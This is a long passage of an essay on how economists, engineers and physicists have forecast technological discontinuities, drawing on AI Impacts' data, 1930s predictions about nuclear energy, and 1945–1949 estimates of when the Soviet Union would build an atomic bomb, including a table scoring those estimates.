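# How economists, engineers and natural scientists forecast past technological breaks, and what their records imply for AI forecasts

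## What a technological discontinuity is, and what there is to forecast about one

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines, materials and techniques people will invent and when, how well the inventions will work, and how widely they will spread. Governments and firms have practised it in some form for more than a century. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which fields of research would matter to its armed forces. The US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* traces the modern practice to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the Army Air Forces in 1945.

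A technological discontinuity is a jump in a measure of technology far above its earlier trend. Such jumps are harder to forecast than the continuation of a trend already under way, which is what many forecasts predict. Economists, engineers and natural scientists have all made forecasts about nuclear energy, computers, the internet and genome sequencing, and they now make them about artificial intelligence. Comparing their records requires distinguishing jumps from fast but steady progress, and taking care over what each forecaster was trying to predict.

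### Measuring a jump in years

The fullest count of past jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts, a small research group, updated until 2020 to judge whether AI is likely to advance abruptly. It measures each jump by how many years early the progress came, compared with the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it.

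How far a technology jumps ahead of the earlier trend depends heavily on how one draws that trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a straight line or a constant percentage rate unless the data plainly had another shape. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a constant-percentage trend. But the size of British warships had been following an increasingly steep curve, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

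Nuclear weapons are a clearer case. Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT needed to match one unit of its own mass. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then reached around 4,500. On these rounded figures, effectiveness doubled twice in a millennium, and the bomb added about eleven more doublings, or some 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a figure of around 7,000 years, based on the group's own data. A straight-line trend, or one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000. The exact number is unreliable, but the jump is large on any reasonable trend.

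The cause is physical, since nuclear reactions release on the order of a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) points out that the range between the two has an empty stretch spanning a factor of about a thousand, so chemists had no series of slightly better explosives to develop along the way.

The same bombs show no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent (in 2014 dollars) once the factories existed, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT bought in 1920 cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the nuclear price covers the weapon. Whether a technology is discontinuous therefore depends on the measure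 used. The atomic bomb was a break in how much explosive power one aircraft could carry, but it may not have been one in explosive power per dollar.

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it examined, and ten events account for all of these jumps. The share among trends in general is at most about a third, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

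### Smooth curves with abrupt effects

Computing fits this scheme less neatly. The economist William Nordhaus measured computing performance by the speed and cost of standard calculations. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) found that performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), estimated that performance grew perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the war, and by 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001.

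Growth of 55 percent a year multiplies a quantity by nine in five years and by about 6,400 in twenty. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, such growth is a straight line. Actual growth was less steady. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, it was less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent from 1980 to 2001. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) shows that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly since then, with a slowdown only from the mid-2010s. The change in the 1940s was chiefly in the rate of growth, and the decades that followed look more like sustained growth than a single jump.

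A smooth trend like this can still have sudden effects. If the cost of a calculation falls at the same pace, a use that is a hundred times too expensive today becomes affordable in a little over ten years. People waiting for that price experience a break, even though the cost fell smoothly. Such an abrupt social effect differs from a technological discontinuity and requires a different forecast.

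Steady improvement in a technology can produce a sudden jump in a record when it crosses a threshold, and someone who watches the right trend may see the jump coming. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about the speed of a fast ocean liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved year by year, but did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because none had the range. When Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to some 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace argues that an observer who followed rocket speeds could have foreseen a similar jump, the arrival of the intercontinental missile in 1957.

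The internet developed while telecommunications capacity was growing steadily. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none in telecommunications capacity multiplied by distance between 1840 and 2015, and none in total transatlantic bandwidth between 1956 and 2018. The arrival of the web in 1989 caused no such jump in either measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, did produce a jump of over 2,000 years in the speed of sending a short message, though a ship was still faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words.

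Genomics is an intermediate case. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of reading DNA at the centres it funds since 2001, and compares it with Moore's law, here taken as a doubling of computing power every two years. In January 2008, when the centres switched to second-generation sequencing machines, the cost began to fall faster than Moore's law. In *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing*, the computing and energy researcher Koomey quotes the newspaper's figures for the cost of sequencing a human genome, which were $8.9 million in July 2007 and $10,500 four years later. At the pace of Moore's law, that nearly 850-fold fall would have taken about 19 years, so sequencing was some 15 years ahead. By AI Impacts' thresholds this would count as a moderate discontinuity at most, and it took place over four years. NHGRI's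 figures also exclude the cost of analysing and interpreting the sequence, which must be done before any medical use.

### Four questions in one

People who ask whether a technology will arrive are usually asking several questions at once. The National Academies define technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or rate of diffusion of something useful. A forecaster can ask whether a technology is possible, when somebody will build it, how fast it will improve, and what it will change. Answers to the first three questions are capability forecasts, which concern what a technology will be able to do or when it will exist. An answer to the fourth is an effect forecast, which concerns output, jobs, health or war once the technology exists. The Academies' definition includes diffusion but leaves out most of these effects.

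The *Great Eastern* shows the difference between the two kinds. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was right that a ship of that size could be built and could cross oceans, but there was never enough traffic to fill it. The ship lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. Penicillin also worked, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, which were already in a long decline, when it arrived. This was partly because the previous drug was already effective, though terrible to take. American cotton production was growing very fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 and kept growing at about the same rate afterward.

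Forecasters who appear to disagree may therefore be answering different questions. A physicist can show that a reaction can release energy without predicting when a power station will open. An economist who expects the station to add little to national income may still agree that it will run. A single score for accuracy would mix up forecasts of what is technically possible with forecasts of timing and economic effect.

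### What a forecaster assumes at the start

A modelling prior is a forecaster's starting assumption about how things change, made before looking at the particular case. In 1938, a forecaster who started from the history of explosives would have expected the next one to be slightly better than the last, while one who started by comparing the energies of nuclear and chemical reactions would have allowed for a factor of many thousands. Both could have known the same facts but chosen different ones to start from.

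Such habits may partly come from professional training. Physicists learn to ask what the laws of nature permit, and may accept a huge change if no law forbids it. Engineers think about what can be built with the equipment, materials and people available, and are used to performance or cost improving at a steady rate. Biologists look for mechanisms, which may lead them to expect a treatment once they understand the cause of a disease. Economists tend to expect diminishing returns, where each extra unit of effort yields less than the last, and to ask how large a share of the economy a new technique affects.

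This hypothesis could fail in at least two ways. The differences within a profession may be as large as those between professions. Or the questions forecasters are asked may matter more than their training. People ask physicists whether something is possible and economists what it will be worth, so the answers would differ even if both groups reasoned alike.

A prior that worked well once may not work again. Physicists thought a successful theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, ruled out materials that conduct electricity without resistance above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found one that did so above 90 kelvin, an advance equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The National Academies repeat forecasting specialist John Vanston's advice to look at a problem from at least two perspectives, for example by extending past trends and by asking experts who doubt that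 the trends will hold.

### Scoring an old forecast

Testing any of this requires marking old forecasts as right or wrong, and most are hard to mark. A forecast needs wording that allows only one reading, a date, and an outcome that somebody measured. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) draws on a collection of old forecasts for examples that do and don't meet these conditions. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against a record. A 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The phrase "having the bomb" has caused a similar problem.

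Judging a forecaster fairly takes more than clearly worded forecasts. If half of a person's predictions come true, the person was well calibrated if they were 50 percent confident in each, but poorly calibrated if they were 90 percent confident. Most old forecasts don't state a probability. Forecasts also differ in difficulty. Anyone can be right by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion, so a fair test compares the forecast with a simple alternative, such as an extension of the existing trend. Muehlhauser found that past exercises rarely allow for this comparison.

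Popular collections of failed predictions skip all these steps, and some don't check that anyone made the prediction. The University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers* attributes the best-known entry, which is its title, to Thomas Watson, chairman of IBM, in 1943. Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, doubts that he said it. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) cites the article in which Maney checked about half a dozen such sayings from the technology industry and found one to be genuine.

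In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, the editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, could trace the remark no further back than a 1981 book of misguided predictions. In the version Shapiro discusses, the speaker is Watson's son. According to IBM, the son was telling stockholders in April 1953 about a sales trip for a single model, the 701. The company had shown its plans to some 20 possible customers, hoped for five orders and came home with 18. This was a real forecast, too low by more than a factor of three, but it covered one model on one sales trip rather than the world market.

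Even if the quotations were genuine, the larger problem of selection would remain. A list of failed forecasts doesn't show how many forecasts the same people, or their colleagues, got right. Lists of successful forecasts likewise leave out the failures. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on one kind of list or the other.

The remedy is to choose the forecasters before looking at their results. *Futurist predictions* (Luu) takes them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky 2022) reports on a review Karnofsky commissioned of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky's choice seems safer, because a futurist may be well known for a prediction that came true by luck, while these three were famous mostly for their stories.

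The historical record is selective about technologies as well as people. Nuclear energy, computing, the internet and genome sequencing all arrived, so anyone who called them impossible now looks foolish. We have no similar list of machines that were never built, so the people who correctly dismissed them get little credit.

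## Reasoning from physical law: physicists on nuclear energy, 1933 to 1941

Physicists who made forecasts about nuclear energy began with the outer bound set by known laws, such as the most energy that a pound of matter could release. They then had to find a route within that bound, meaning a process that people could start and keep going. The bound was known by 1915, when the chemist Frederick Soddy, a former colleague of Ernest Rutherford, said in a lecture that radioactive elements gave off nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had ever obtained from a similar weight of matter. He added that nobody yet knew how to release it at will. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) covers the argument over that missing route through the next 25 years.

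Reasoning from physical law can go wrong in two ways. A forecaster can mistake the lack of a known route for proof that none exists, or apply the right law but base the answer on a single badly measured quantity. Physicists, both optimists and doubters, made both mistakes about nuclear energy.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was talking moonshine. In the newspaper version that Badash and colleagues quote, he was referring only to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", though people often cite the remark as a great scientist's blunder.

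Arithmetic supported this view. The year before, two of Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge had split lithium nuclei with a machine that fired protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, accelerating the protons took about six million times as much energy as the splits released.

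Other versions of the remark are less careful, and Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) prints two of them. The summary in *Nature* omits the qualification about present means. According to a biography of Rutherford, he doubted that people would ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. The newspaper version is a correct statement about 1933, while the biography's is a forecast that failed. Rutherford's other statements are mixed. In a 1922 letter he told a friend not to worry, because if atoms could be made to disintegrate on a large scale, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities if someone could produce them cheaply.

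Physicists with similar training disagreed throughout these years. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University sided with Rutherford in 1933, while Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley thought the problem was hitting nuclei accurately. Albert Einstein was reported in 1934 as calling the effort fruitless. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. A few weeks later, Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. They all accepted the same bound but disagreed over whether to expect a method that nobody had yet found. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau gave the best answer in 1934. He thought nuclear energy looked like fiction as long as physicists used charged particles, but that a reaction set off by neutrons would solve the problem if it released more neutrons. He was right, though he gave no date and no reason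 to think that such a reaction existed.

### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. He recalled realizing, as he crossed a street, that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off the next. This answered Rutherford's objection, since the reaction would supply its own projectiles. Neutrons also carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them.

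Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about a war with atomic bombs, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He foresaw that neutrons could carry a chain reaction, that it would need a minimum quantity of material, and that it could cause violent explosions. But he did not foresee fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces, so he didn't know which element to use.

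Szilard's first choice was beryllium. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break up and release energy, and it was a puzzle that it didn't do so by itself. The reasoning was sound, but it relied on a published mass for helium that was wrong. Hans Bethe later found the error, and beryllium turned out to be stable. An early draft of the patent also mentioned uranium and thorium as unstable elements, but Szilard based this on their emission of alpha particles, which is a different process from fission.

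Szilard then proposed to test all 92 elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried but failed to raise the £2,000 this would cost. In 1938 Szilard experimented with indium and found that it would not work either. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, Herbert Anderson, then a graduate student at Columbia, dates the discovery in Berlin of fission, the process Szilard had been missing, to the following day. Szilard cancelled the withdrawal by telegram five weeks later.

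### Fission and the ten percent

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Each split nucleus released about 200 million electron volts. Nobody had predicted fission, and Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, contrasts it with particles such as the neutrino, which theorists had predicted long before anyone detected them.

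Even after news of fission arrived, some physicists argued that it was impossible. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" this from the energy barrier that keeps particles inside a nucleus. A few hours later he saw the signals on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he was suggesting that fission should also release neutrons. His proof was about particles escaping through the barrier, but in fission the whole nucleus stretches and divides. Otto Frisch, who had worked out the physics of fission with his aunt Lise Meitner, first thought a chain reaction was impossible because uranium deposits still exist. Like Rutherford's argument about the old planet, this shows only that ore in the ground does not explode, and leaves open what people might make from the ore.

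The best-known forecast of 1939 came from Enrico Fermi, who had just moved from Rome to Columbia. Szilard wanted the possibility of a chain reaction kept secret and asked Rabi to tell Fermi so. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if it means that they might die of it.

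Unlike most old forecasts, this one includes a probability, but it is still hard to score. It covers two steps at once, and experiments in New York and Paris settled the question about neutrons by March. A single 10 percent estimate for something that then happens doesn't show that the forecaster was badly calibrated. Szilard is also the only source for the exchange, and he told the story some twenty years later.

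Rabi's point was about how to act on a 10 percent chance. He did not dispute the figure, and had agreed with Rutherford in 1933. People now use the exchange as a parable in arguments about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that Fermi reconsidered after hearing Rabi's answer. Szilard's own account does not mention this, and says that he and Fermi remained divided from that day on.

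### Two ideas of what was conservative

Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but differed on what that meant. Fermi played down the possibility of a chain reaction because, as scientists usually do, he wanted to avoid claiming more than the evidence supported. Szilard wanted to assume that the reaction would work and take every precaution, in case Germany achieved one first. Either approach was consistent with the 10 percent estimate.

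Szilard and Fermi first clashed over publication. Szilard wanted to withhold the results on neutrons, while Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but agreed to go along with a majority. Then Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its own results, and Fermi insisted on publishing too. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), physicists' self-censorship was not fairly complete until more than a year later. Szilard had good reason to worry, since Badash and colleagues trace the first official German moves to a paper that the Paris group published on 22 April 1939. A week later, a meeting in Germany decided to secure all the uranium in the country. Withholding the New York results alone would not have prevented this, because the paper came from Paris.

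Szilard and Fermi also disagreed about pace. In July 1939 Szilard concluded that a reactor using natural uranium looked promising, and he wanted to go straight to a large trial. Fermi, who was spending the summer on cosmic rays, responded coolly. Anderson, who worked with both, writes that Szilard had no hard evidence and argued that any other assumption would be too risky. Fermi wanted measurements. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

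Fermi was optimistic about a chain reaction but had doubts about the bomb. Early in 1939 he told Anderson that they would be the first to make a chain reaction, and in December 1942 his team did. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, reports that when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited from Britain in the spring of 1941, Fermi had no interest in bombs and wanted only to find out whether a reactor would work. She also quotes Szilard as saying that he and Fermi rarely disagreed on scientific or technical matters, and that they argued about how to act with a war approaching. If so, their shared training did little to determine what purpose either of them thought a forecast should serve.

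### From tons to kilograms

Bohr's doubts were instead about industry and money. In February 1939 he suggested that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, an isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic mass) that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. That spring he told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could separate enough of it for a bomb, because doing so would take the entire efforts of a country. He did not think the laws of physics ruled out a bomb. In April he told the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. He was roughly right about the scale of the work, since the American project eventually cost two billion dollars, but he was wrong to conclude that no country would make the effort.

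He also overlooked a way round the problem. In May 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner pointed out to Szilard that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that might undergo fission. Szilard admits that neither he nor Fermi had thought of this.

The difficulty of separation depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. In March 1939 Szilard thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. He repeated this warning in the letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted for Einstein that August. In Britain the government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, believed that nobody could make a bomb, and research on uranium came close to stopping.

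Then Frisch, by now at Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen if one had a large sample of pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, but had put no numbers into it because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. Early in 1940 the two men guessed the values and got a critical mass far below the tons people had been thinking of. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, by the American Nuclear Society (ANS), gives their answer as about 600 grams. The part of their memorandum written for non-scientists, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Seeing a Super-Bomb*, gives it as about one pound.

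The modern value is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times the estimate of 600 grams. Even so, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis fundamentally sound. The important question in 1940 was whether an aeroplane could carry such a weapon, and it could with either amount. This was partly luck, because Frisch and Peierls could not have known that their error would not change the answer. The error also made separation look like far less work than it was. The memorandum revived the British project, and in the autumn of 1941 Oliphant took its argument to physicists in the United States.

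### How well the doubters reasoned

Badash and colleagues judge fairly leniently those who doubted before 1939 that nuclear energy could be used. The hopeful forecasts all relied on making known reactions more efficient, and those reactions used up far more energy than they released. In four decades of experiments, physicists had seen only small particles come off a nucleus. They also had reason to think nuclei lie too far apart for the break-up of one to disturb the next. Doubt was reasonable on that evidence, and the optimists had no better evidence. Lawrence's marksmanship never produced useful energy. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected eventual success, but only after travel to the moon.

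But some doubters reasoned badly even from what they knew. Measurements of atomic masses already implied that splitting heavy nuclei or joining light ones would release energy, yet hardly anyone discussed splitting. Around 1930, Robert Millikan of Caltech used these measurements to argue that mankind could do no "titanic physical damage". He reasoned that only the heavy elements could release energy by breaking up, and that they make up less than one percent of all matter. He left out the joining of light nuclei, which other physicists had been discussing for a decade. He also overlooked that one percent of the Earth's crust is a very large amount of material.

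The doubts that remained after the discovery of fission are harder to judge. Many physicists in 1939 thought that a bomb was possible but that the next generation would build it. The evidence for this is partly recollection. More than four decades later, Badash and colleagues sent questionnaires to 70 scientists who had been active in 1939, and 37 replied. Still, the view made sense given what governments then spent on science. Between 1935 and 1939, neither the US Army nor the US Navy spent more than seven million dollars a year on research. At that rate, the bomb would have taken either service's entire research budget for nearly 300 years.

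## Reasoning from industrial capacity: when the Soviet Union would have the bomb

After August 1945, Americans knew that an atomic bomb was possible and asked how soon the Soviet Union would have one. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. In the four years between, engineers, physicists, company executives and intelligence analysts all forecast when it would get the bomb. Their forecasts are the closest thing to a controlled test of forecasters with different training, although the forecasters also differed in what they knew and what they wanted. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that the problem was unusually simple because it involved one rival and a technology that Americans already knew in detail.

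### Adding up the plants

The industrial-capacity prior is the assumption that a technology arrives when a country can build everything it requires. Forecasters who use it list the plants, parts, skills and materials, estimate how long each would take to obtain, and add up the times. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, reasoned this way in September 1945. He estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if it made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace.

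Groves had already consulted the companies that built his plants. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) describes a telephone call that May to G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. DuPont had also built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read said the mechanics there were so poor that they "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, even with the blueprints.

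On 1 June 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, put the question to four executives:

- Walter Carpenter of DuPont said that Hanford had taken 27 months and the help of at least 10,000 other companies. He thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even if they started with the basic plans.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse, which made equipment for separating uranium isotopes with magnets, allowed nine months for a pilot plant if captured Germans helped, and at least three years for a full one.
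- James Rafferty of Union Carbide ran the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated isotopes by passing uranium gas through more than five million delicate barriers. He said at least ten years, five of them for the barrier alone, or at least three if the Soviets obtained the secrets by espionage or other means.
- James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that the Soviets could make equipment precise enough for a plant like his.

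The executives' forecasts were for plants, and a bomb would take somewhat longer. But a country needs only one working route to a bomb, and the Americans had built several kinds of plant because they didn't know which would succeed. The shortest estimate therefore mattered most, and only one of the estimates reached ten years. Even so, Houghton writes that the testimony made Groves more confident that the Soviets would need over a decade.

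His public estimates then grew longer. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" its effort was. In November he told the Senate 15 to 20 years, probably 20, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, and added that if he was wrong, it might be 40 or 50 years. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even with the complete American blueprints, since the Oak Ridge diffusion plant alone had needed 12,000 construction drawings. Rafferty, whose company ran that plant, had said that with the secrets it might take three years.

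### The forecasts and their errors

Scientists mostly gave earlier dates. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, gave the Soviets three or four years at most. In October Leo Szilard told Congress it would take them six. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, after considering each country's motives, scientists, technical ability, starting point and access to uranium. Harrison Brown, who had worked on plutonium, wrote that year that the American monopoly might last only three more years. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at General Electric, also said three years. He had visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, according to Time's *Science* column.

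The table adds two people with neither kind of training, Senator Arthur Vandenberg and the journalist William Laurence. It also includes an engineer writing in *Look* magazine, whose forecast appears in Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). The error is the implied year minus 1949, so a plus sign means the forecast date was too late.

| Forecaster | Training or occupation | Date of forecast | Year implied | Error in years |
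|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, DuPont | Executive | June 1945 | 1949–50 at the earliest (plant only) | 0 to +1, or more |
| Bucher, Westinghouse | Executive | June 1945 | 1948 at the earliest (plant only) | −1 or later |
| Rafferty, Union Carbide | Executive | June 1945 | 1955 at the earliest, or 1948 with American secrets (plant only) | +6 or later; −1 or later with secrets |
| White, Tennessee Eastman | Executive | June 1945 | No year | Cannot be scored |
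| Franck committee | Mostly physicists and chemists | June 1945 | 1948–49 | −1 to 0 |
| Groves | Engineer | September 1945 | 1952–55 | +3 to +6 |
| Groves | Engineer | October 1945 | 1950–65 | +1 to +16 |
| Szilard | Physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | +2 |
| Groves | Engineer | November 1945 | 1960–65 | +11 to +16 |
| Langmuir | Chemist and physicist | November 1945 | 1948 | −1 |
| Vandenberg | Politician | December 1945 | 1947 | −2 |
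| Bethe and Seitz | Physicists | 1946 | 1951 | +2 |
| Brown | Physicist and geochemist | 1946 | 1949 | 0 |
| US central intelligence | Physicists and engineers | October 1946 | 1950–53 | +1 to +4 |
| Oppenheimer | Physicist | April 1948 | "A long time to come" | Cannot be scored |
| Compton | Physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps 1970 | +3 to +21 |
| Groves | Engineer | June 1948 | 1955 at the earliest | +6 or later |
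| CIA | Physicists and engineers | July 1948 | Probably 1953, 1950 at the earliest | +4 (+1 for the earliest date) |
| Engineer in *Look* | Engineer | 1948 | 1954 | +5 |
| Laurence | Journalist | November 1948 | 1952 | +3 |

In 1945 and 1946 the scientists' forecasts ranged from one year too early to two years too late, while Groves's were one to sixteen years too late. By 1948 the scientists' advantage is much less clear. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory where the Franck committee worked, said that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that 1970 would not surprise him. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave no date. He told a hearing in 1954 that it had been "a bad guess".

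The early forecasts may also make the scientists look more accurate than they were. Some are warnings that people collected after the test, when everybody wanted to know who had been right. According to Houghton, American scientists and officials generally expected before the test that the Soviet Union would not have the bomb until 1953 or later.

### Why real obstacles gave the wrong date

Groves was right about what would be difficult. According to Gordin, a shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project most. Soviet physicists had begun work on the science in the middle of the war. Groves's mistake was to ask how fast such an economy could overcome these obstacles under normal priorities, when Stalin could put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's needs and take factories from Central and Eastern Europe.

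Some forecasters saw this possibility without giving it much weight. Groves's October range depended on how hard the Soviets tried. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported the official view that the Soviet Union could not concentrate enough effort on a bomb without dangerously neglecting other major developments. He treated this as a reason to expect delay, although a government could choose to accept the neglect. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research, wrote in 1949 that a dictatorship "can order effort, no matter how much it hurts". He still thought it lacked the resourcefulness of free men, and expected some years to pass before the United States and the Soviet Union both had large stocks of bombs.

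The engineers also assumed that the Soviets would follow the American route, an error that Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls mirror-imaging. Uranium is the clearest example. Groves had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known supply, much of it rich ore from the Belgian Congo. Official minutes from 1945, published by the U.S. State Department, record the view that using the Soviet Union's low-grade deposits would take a revolution in extraction technique. The Soviets used them anyway. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reports that some of their ore contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the Americans had ore with 50 percent or more.

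The forecasts also left out espionage. The Soviets had several well-placed agents in the Manhattan Project, and Gordin writes that Groves, who knew the most about this, seems not to have considered it in his estimates. Rafferty had put the minimum time for a diffusion plant at ten years without the secrets and three years with them. Houghton cautions that stolen information could not replace competent scientists or make up for weak industry. It could save scientists from repeating experiments, and so could the public knowledge that the bomb worked. Three hundred Los Alamos scientists made the point about public knowledge in a September 1945 memorandum, which also warned against using the American timetable as a guide.

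The physicists' more accurate dates are only weak evidence that they reasoned better. Gordin argues that they thought the secret of the bomb lay in the physics, which was not especially hard, and so gave too little weight to the industrial work. Stalin then forced that work to go faster than an ordinary government could have managed, which the physicists hadn't foreseen and which partly offset their error. This explanation fits Bethe and Seitz less well than some of the others, because they did consider technical ability and uranium, and their date was still two years too late.

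### Physicists using the engineers' method

At the CIA, physicists and engineers worked on the same estimates. Steury writes that many of the analysts came from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made this impossible. They then based their estimates on industrial capacity, resources and the size of the sites, and used the American project as a timetable.

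In a June 1947 report, analysts judged that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor. The Americans had first operated such a reactor in December 1942 and tested their first bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. The analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit" for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one four months before that date.

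US intelligence forecasts became less accurate after 1946. That year, analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

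The analysts had evidence that should have led them to forecast an earlier bomb. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of this purity is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the CIA could think of no other use for so much of it. The shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for this. Those surveys included only the ore found when few people had any reason to look for uranium.

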